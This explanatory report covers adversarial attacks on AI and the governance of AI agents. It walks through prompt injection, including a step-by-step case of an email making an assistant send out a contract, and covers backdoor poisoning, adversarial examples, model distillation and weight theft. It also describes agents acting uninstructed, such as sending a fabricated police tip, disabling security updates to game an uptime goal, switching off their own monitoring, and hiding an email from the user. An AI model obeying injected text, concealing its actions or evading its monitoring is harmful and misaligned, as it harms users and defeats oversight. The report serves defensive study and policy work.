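# Adversarial AI and the governance of AI agents in cybersecurity and national security policy

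## What are adversarial AI and AI agent governance?

Adversarial AI means attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems and attacks that use them. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. AI agent governance means the rules, controls and duties by which organisations and states authorise and oversee AI agents and answer for what they do. The two subjects overlap whenever an agent causes damage, because it is hard to decide who should be held responsible, or how to prevent a repeat, without knowing whether someone attacked the agent.

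On 18 July 2026 a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that, according to Anthropic, the tip went undetected for 72 days. An investigator who had only the tip would have to consider three possible explanations: an outsider planted text that the model read and obeyed, someone with legitimate access asked for a false report, or the model wrote and sent the tip without being asked.

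An investigator first has to find out whether the agent filed the report because of planted text, because a user asked for it, or without being asked. If text was planted, there is an attacker to find and a channel to close, and other agents may have read the same text. If a user asked for the report, the remedy lies mostly with that user. If nobody asked, looking for an intruder wastes time, and the developer has to examine how it trained the model, what task it set and why the model could reach a police tip line. The question comes up often enough to matter. According to the Mitiga executive, four AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His own count is over 80, though he works for a company that sells security.

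### Target, tool or source

An AI system can be the target of an attack, an attacker's tool, or a source of harm with no attacker involved.

Prompt injection, the attack on agents that matters most for what follows, uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of an agent that monitors an inbox, reads an attacker's instructions in a phishing email, and downloads malware. Attackers can also compromise a model before deployment by planting material in its training data (data poisoning) or by building in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

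When AI is the attacker's tool, the victim may not use AI at all. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts for reconnaissance against Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring software, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). The AI system that produced the scripts had presumably worked as the attackers intended.

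An agent can itself be the source of harm. The Australian directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime. It disables security updates because they require reboots, which reduce uptime. No outsider is involved, and the agent does well by the measure its designers gave it. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

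These situations can overlap. The hijacked email agent is first the target of an injection and then a tool against the organisation that uses it. Published schemes also classify these situations differently. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) treats AI as a tool for offence, a tool for defence and a target, and notes that these perspectives are not mutually exclusive. It has no separate category for an agent that does harm unprompted, although it includes the lack of guarantees about AI behaviour among the things that distinguish the present moment. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, likewise sorts AI's roles into two categories, victim or target and deceiver. The deceiver may serve an attacker, as a better phisher, or a defender, as a decoy system that draws intruders in.

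An older scheme, from a 2021 white paper, divided AI incidents into intentional and unintentional. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, showed it at a government workshop in May 2026. The scheme classed backdoors and data poisoning as intentional, and "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional, along with user error and discrimination. The idea of an AI system exceeding its authority therefore predates current agents, but in 2021 it was one entry in a list of malfunctions.

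### What an agent consists of

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. They then train it further to answer questions and follow requests. Its behaviour is probabilistic, and the National Academies explain that even expert users may be unable to predict or explain what such a system does in some situations. This unpredictability is a larger problem when another program will execute the model's output as a command than when the model is used as a chatbot.

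An agent puts other parts around the model. Take one that handles a company's purchasing:

- The model reads a supplier's message and selects the next step.
- Tools let it act on that choice, for instance by searching the web, sending an email or approving a payment.
- Memory holds what it has learned earlier in the task or in previous tasks.
- Planning software breaks the goal into steps and returns the result of each step to the model.
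- Access rights (or privileges) determine which accounts, files and systems the tools can reach.

Engineers call the software around the model a harness, or scaffolding. Some agents can create other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of the job. The developer, which builds the model or agent, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which puts it into use and typically sets its access rights.

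Each part of an AI agent gives an attacker another way to attack it. A web search adds text from strangers to the model's input, and a tool can return instructions along with its results. The parts also determine how much damage an attack can do, since a model with no tools can mislead a reader but cannot pay an invoice.

Security specialists describe damage to information as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter it without authority, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. An AI purchasing agent could harm confidentiality by leaking a contract, integrity by changing the bank details in one, and availability by repeating requests in a loop until the company's systems slow down. These three properties underlie the US legal definition of a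 cybersecurity incident.

Least privilege is the principle that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate what happens without it, using a purchasing agent like the one above. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

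This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks access tricks a trusted program into using its access for them. The attacker does not have to break into the payment system, because the agent is already allowed in. The audit log then records actions by an authorised agent, which look legitimate, and this delays discovery. An investigator who reads only that log could easily conclude that the agent had malfunctioned on its own.

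Tighter permissions would have made the theft smaller but would not have ruled it out, because an agent that approves payments needs some power to approve them, and an attacker can misuse that power. The agencies seem to accept this limit. They recommend least privilege, but they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is strict, since much of the appeal of agents lies in using them for riskier or more sensitive work.

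### Control incidents

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined the term "SI control incident" for harm that begins with the agent itself. The definition appears in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

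"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, and the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A system called SI therefore need not surpass human ability, although "superintelligence" has that meaning in most earlier writing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes.

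A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits to define the scope of the task or to keep humans in charge. They may be explicit or implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the particular action. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect outsiders. For example, an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a laboratory and did nothing else could qualify. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

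The definition depends mostly on the word "uninstructed", which describes an action that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. In a footnote, the agencies say they count actions that result from a prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This sense of "instructed" is wider than the everyday one. An agent that obeys a hidden line on a web page has followed an instruction, even though its owner never gave it and would have objected.

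The definition also separates a goal from the steps towards it. The operator of the uptime agent told it to keep the system running, but not to disable security updates, so disabling them was uninstructed. In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That is a fair summary, though mandates can be vague. Someone who tells an agent to test a company's defences "by whatever means work" has directed it towards some kind of intrusion, and people may later disagree about which intrusions the instruction covered.

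NIST and its partners distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to. But the agencies also list control incidents that can occur without a break-in, such as unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised movements of physical machinery and unauthorised messages to outside parties. The Philadelphia tip counts as an unauthorised message if nobody instructed the model to send it.

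The contrast is less sharp in law. The statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident covers threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and also violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. Read literally, the second part would cover many uninstructed actions that damage no computer.

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls excluding injected and backdoored agents a blind spot, because a company whose systems an agent has damaged needs help regardless of why the agent caused the damage. He is right about the company's position, but the exclusion sensibly separates failures of the agent from successful attacks on it. A hijacked agent can still cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which response procedures already exist.

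More seriously, the definition requires a fact that responders may not have. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents reported that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture a prompt injection. They also said that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A company may therefore know within an hour that its agent deleted a database, but not know for weeks, if ever, whether anyone instructed it to. Until then, the company has to contain the agent without knowing which kind of incident it faces.

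### How the two fields met

Attacks on machine learning entered security policy as a branch of cybersecurity. Buchanan's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divided the field under four headings. Offence covered how machine learning might help intruders, and defence covered how it might help detect and repel them. Adversarial learning covered the weaknesses of machine learning systems and of the data they depend on. The fourth heading covered overarching questions, including accidents and strategic stability. None of the four was about the authority under which an AI system acts.

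That question was less urgent when a person or a conventional program acted on a model's output. An attacker could fool a classifier into giving a wrong answer, but the classifier couldn't act on it. An agent with a payment tool can act on its own wrong answer by making a payment. The National Academies describe this as a shift from passive tools that support human decisions to systems that act with increasing autonomy, where an error or manipulation can spread through an automated workflow before anyone reviews it.

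Organisations designed their controls over who may do what around employees. An employee has one identity, notices when a request is odd, and can explain a decision or lose a job over it. Several agents may share one credential, and an agent may pass work to sub-agents that no manager approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate well to agents. They still want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, arguing that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. This seems right for attacks on agents, but it is less obviously enough when nobody has attacked the agent, because access controls and patches do little to establish whether an action within the agent's permissions was one its operator wanted.

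NIST is considering guidance that would treat the two problems separately. It plans to revise its main handbook on incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The reasoning is that a technically secure system can still do harm. This division does not quite match the October definition, because Part B would include misuse, whereas a control incident excludes anything the operator directed. If a fraudster used his own agent to deceive a bank, the fraud would fall under Part B but would not be a control incident, because the agent followed its operator's instructions.

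## How can a trained model be fooled, corrupted or stolen?

To find out whether someone attacked an AI system, an investigator has to ask what an attacker could have accessed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, classifies them partly by this access. An attacker who controls only a model's inputs can fool it, while one who can add to its training data can corrupt it. A customer who can send the model enough questions can train an imitation on its answers. An intruder can steal the model itself by copying its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine its outputs.

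The taxonomy covers both predictive AI, such as spam filters and face recognition, and generative AI, such as language models. It separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design and weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has such proofs for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

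### Small changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. A person who looks at the altered photograph still sees a stop sign, but the model reports a speed limit sign. (Prompt injection also arrives through the input, but it works through instructions.)

A linear model shows why tiny alterations can be enough. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

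score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the model answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero, and the attacker may change each input by at most e. The attacker lowers the score most by subtracting e from every input with a positive weight and adding e to every input with a negative one. All the changes then push in the same direction, and the total shift is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

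A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness from 0 to 1. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100, so changing each pixel by e = 0.02 can lower the score by 2.0. An image that scored 1.5 then scores −0.5, and the model no longer classifies it as a stop sign. No pixel has changed by more than 2% of the brightness range, which few people would notice.

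Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and the direction of each change is random, the typical shift is e times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or 0.02. An attacker who chooses the directions can shift the score a hundred times as far. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail against an adversary. The gap grows with the number of inputs. With a million inputs and weights a tenth as large, noise still shifts the score by about 0.02, but the attacker can shift it by 20.

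Neural networks behave roughly linearly over small enough changes to their input. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input value would change the model's error, and use it in place of w. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each, brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

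Attackers without the weights can still query the model repeatedly and infer from its answers which changes to an input help fool it. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives only limited protection against evasion, the taxonomy's name for attacks of this kind.

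Fooling a model with a physical object is harder than with an image file, because a camera captures the object from varying distances and angles and in changing light. An alteration tuned to one photograph may not work in other views, so researchers search for a pattern that works across many simulated ones. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass as someone else, and Eykholt and colleagues fooled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers.

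It is less clear whether these results carry over to military or surveillance imagery. A former CIA official writing in The Cipher Brief gives a hypothetical example of vehicles bearing a pattern that makes a reconnaissance drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. Vassilev and colleagues include radar, lidar and infrared images in their account of these attacks, but the real-world evasion cases they describe are all civilian. The arithmetic above applies to any image, but a sticker that is plain to a car's camera may cover only a few pixels from the air, so the road sign results are weak evidence of success rates against a drone.

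The civilian cases suggest that real attackers seldom use gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, many by people who wore masks or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. A New Jersey man used wigs in what federal prosecutors called a $2.5 million fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, so it can't show how common more sophisticated attacks are.

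The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and feeds them back with the correct labels. This makes training take more computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Many defences that need less computation have failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. The inventors had often tested these defences only against attacks they already knew.

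Randomised smoothing does offer a provable guarantee against small changes to an input. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can shift the vote by only a limited amount. With two classes, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the answer stays the same for any change whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.58. The attack on the stop sign changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, a change of length 2.0, so the guarantee does not cover it. To cover it at the same p, σ would have to be 0.86, which is almost as large as the whole brightness range, and a classifier loses accuracy as the noise grows.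 The guarantee also does not cover large changes to the input, such as those made by wearing a wig.

### Corrupting the training data

Poisoning happens before the model is finished. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which developers can usually detect because its test scores fall. A backdoor is harder to find. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabeled those pictures as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign that class to anything with the patch. Ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor because they do not include its trigger, in this case the patch. Wenger and colleagues later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

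The real-world poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues document all involved systems that kept learning from new data. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after it had interacted with Twitter users for less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter.

Large language models are vulnerable in another way because developers collect much of their training text from the public web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a domain on the list can change what later users download.

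Earlier research expressed the amount of text an attacker would have to plant as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens, and a larger model would require more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

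They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

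The researchers measured success by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of each model's output. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is, and an increase of 50 indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with increases above 200, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack worked about as well on the 13-billion-parameter models as on the smallest, even though the larger models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

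A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model, teaching it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. They found the same in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to answer and refuse requests. They planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

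These results show that large training sets do not dilute poison as people had assumed. They do not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiments did not include a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action in a particular context. The pretrained models also lacked the safety training that commercial models receive before release, and earlier findings on whether backdoors survive such training are inconclusive. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, by amounts that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The team notes that it did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

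The obvious defence is to filter poisoned documents out of the training data. Filters work best when the poison makes up a fairly large share, and the 250-document result suggests that an attacker can succeed with a far smaller one. Dataset publishers can also issue cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader check whether a page has changed since the publisher recorded it. This stops an attacker who later buys the domain and alters the page, but not one who planted the text before the hash was recorded.

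Other defences examine the finished model. Some try to reconstruct the trigger, which is feasible for a fixed patch in an image but much harder when the trigger is a style or a meaning. Another method trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which may require first training thousands of example models. A company that downloads someone else's model may have to check it for backdoors without seeing the training data. Researchers have found that some backdoors persist after the new owner fine-tunes the model or gives it extra safety training. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding software to limit the damage its outputs can do.

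### Copying a model through its answers

A customer who can only query a model can still learn things that its developer wants to keep private, including facts about the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. If a model was trained on records from a study of a rare disease, an attacker who holds someone's medical record could check whether the model's error on it is unusually small, and infer that the person took part in the study.

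Differential privacy, the main defence against leaks of training data, adds noise during training so that including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. (The most common version allows a small chance of exceeding this limit.) A small ε protects people well but reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which corresponds to a factor of about 330 million. A bound that large guarantees very little by itself, although actual leakage may be much lower than the worst case. Differential privacy also does not stop someone from copying the model.

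An attacker can copy a simple model by solving a set of equations. Suppose the linear model above uses the standard logistic function to turn its score into a confidence p, which it reports with each answer. The attacker can recover the score as log(p / (1 − p)), so each query gives one equation in the unknown weights and the constant b. With 10,001 well-chosen queries, the attacker can solve for all 10,000 weights and b. Tramèr and colleagues used methods like this to steal models from several online services.

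Large neural networks are hard to copy exactly, and Jagielski and colleagues showed that building even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable in general. But a competitor only needs a model that does well on the tasks customers pay for. Distillation can produce such a model. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Transcripts of a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, are especially useful for distillation.

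During 2026, US companies and agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 23 February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

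The accounts mostly reached Claude through resellers, because Anthropic does not sell access in China. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have it grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, request metadata and signs in their infrastructure, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

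Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April White House memo in which the presidential science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made this accusation but also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, billions of tokens had been extracted since late 2024 from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

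China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and lacked a legal basis. Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

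The ministry is right that distillation is common, but calling it a neutral technique doesn't answer the accusation, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Anthropic's evidence is detailed and consistent, though outsiders can't check it without the underlying account records. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells a competing product and uses these findings to argue for export controls on chips. A count of exchanges isn't enough to support its claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. DeepSeek, perhaps the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

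Evidence for the later accusations is uneven. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The Information reported in October, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support that report, and that similar outputs alone do not prove copying.

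In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested in these attacks by 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains that the company now restricts the movement of reasoning transcripts between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract them, and bans repeat offenders or caps their use.

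The defences also create problems for legitimate customers. Anthropic estimates that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but that could still block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic's estimates come from internal evaluations, and it says it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

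The reported drop also concerns reasoning data, so it does not measure how good a model someone could still train on Claude's final answers. If the anonymous reports about GPT-6 Astra are correct, the distillers moved to a provider with looser controls. One company's defences would then protect that company but do little to slow the copying overall.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy of the model. The thief can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't ban accounts, block requests or see logs. The thief can also fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests and use it to prepare white-box attacks on the original service.

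A trained model's weights can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes, and a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a remote thief, but they don't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive. At one megabyte per second, sending two terabytes over the network would take about 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

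Researchers have recovered simple neural networks by measuring a device's electromagnetic emissions. Others have extracted more complex image classifiers with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Both methods require being near the hardware or having some access to it, and using a stolen password or a disloyal employee would probably be easier. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios, although trade secrets cover much more than model weights. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only to selected users, according to Security Management. That would be unauthorised use of a hosted model, which the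 company can stop by closing the accounts, but closing accounts would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

Ordinary computer security can protect a model's weights: restricted access, encrypted storage and close monitoring of anyone who uses the files. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity, and they give no failure rates for these measures comparable to the counts of broken defences against adversarial examples. They warn that well-resourced attackers can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. However, many developers publish their weights, so an attacker can search offline for inputs that fool the model, without alerting anyone, and then try them on every product built on it.

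## Why can a document or web page hijack an agent?

An attacker can hijack an agent just by writing something it will read, without having the model's weights or altering its training data. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker talks to the model, for instance by persuading a clinic's chat assistant to disclose another patient's records. It is indirect when the attacker's text sits in an email, file or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. Agent hijacking is an indirect injection that makes an agent take a harmful action. The user is usually the victim of a hijacking, whereas in a jailbreak, a related attack, the user tries to get round the model's rules.

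### How an email can send out a file

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email and reply to any simple messages. The assistant can read the mailbox, open the worker's files and send messages.

1. The harness assembles the model's input: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the worker's request.
2. The model replies with a command to open the inbox. The harness runs the command and adds the text of the emails to the end of the same input.
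3. One email comes from a stranger. It asks about an invoice, and one sentence presents sending a certain contract to an outside address as a step that has to come before any answer.
4. The model now has to continue this input. Its training contained a great many requests followed by the requested action, so it may well produce a command to attach the contract and send it.
5. The harness checks that the command is well formed and that the worker's account may send email. Both are true, so it sends the file.
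6. The model writes its summary, which mentions an invoice query and says that it has replied.

The harness cannot detect that the command in step 4 originated with the stranger. To distinguish between sources, developers put special markers around each part of the input and train the model to give the developer's and the user's words priority over anything in a document. But the markers are also text in the same stream, and the priority is a learned tendency that a well-chosen sentence can override.

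A user may never notice that an agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Most agents record their tool calls, but these records are long and few users read them.

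### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

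In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. One of his examples is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can keep them apart. A language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token, and has no separate channel for receiving the CV only as data.

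He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model, he argues, they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to establish better habits.

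CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) presents hijacking as the latest form of an old problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. This is compatible with the NCSC argument, because the problem can be old even though its earlier remedy depends on a feature that language models lack.

The argument applies only to current language models, and somebody may yet design one with a real second channel. It also shows only that nobody can rule out injections, not how often they succeed. A model that resisted all but one in a billion would be safe enough for most purposes.

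### How often hijackings succeed in tests

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking.

CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters text written to direct it to a harmful one. The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time.

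CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks against this particular model. They used some of the office tasks to develop the attacks and held back others for testing, on which the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system under attack. The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11% measured little beyond its resistance to attacks already in circulation.

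CAISI also examined five harmful tasks separately. They ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. Stealing the files succeeded less often than most, while downloading and running a malicious program succeeded often. Running a malicious program is one of the worst outcomes because it can give the attacker control of the user's computer.

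Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, organised a much larger test in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every type of violation on the list. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For prohibited actions, as opposed to statements or leaks, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

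Developers had spent years training chatbots to refuse bad requests from users, which may explain part of this gap. But the participants chose their own targets and methods, so the contest was not a controlled comparison. The percentages are also per session, and a session could include several attempts. Across all 1.8 million attempts, the success rate was about 3.4%.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a later Gray Swan contest that tested only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

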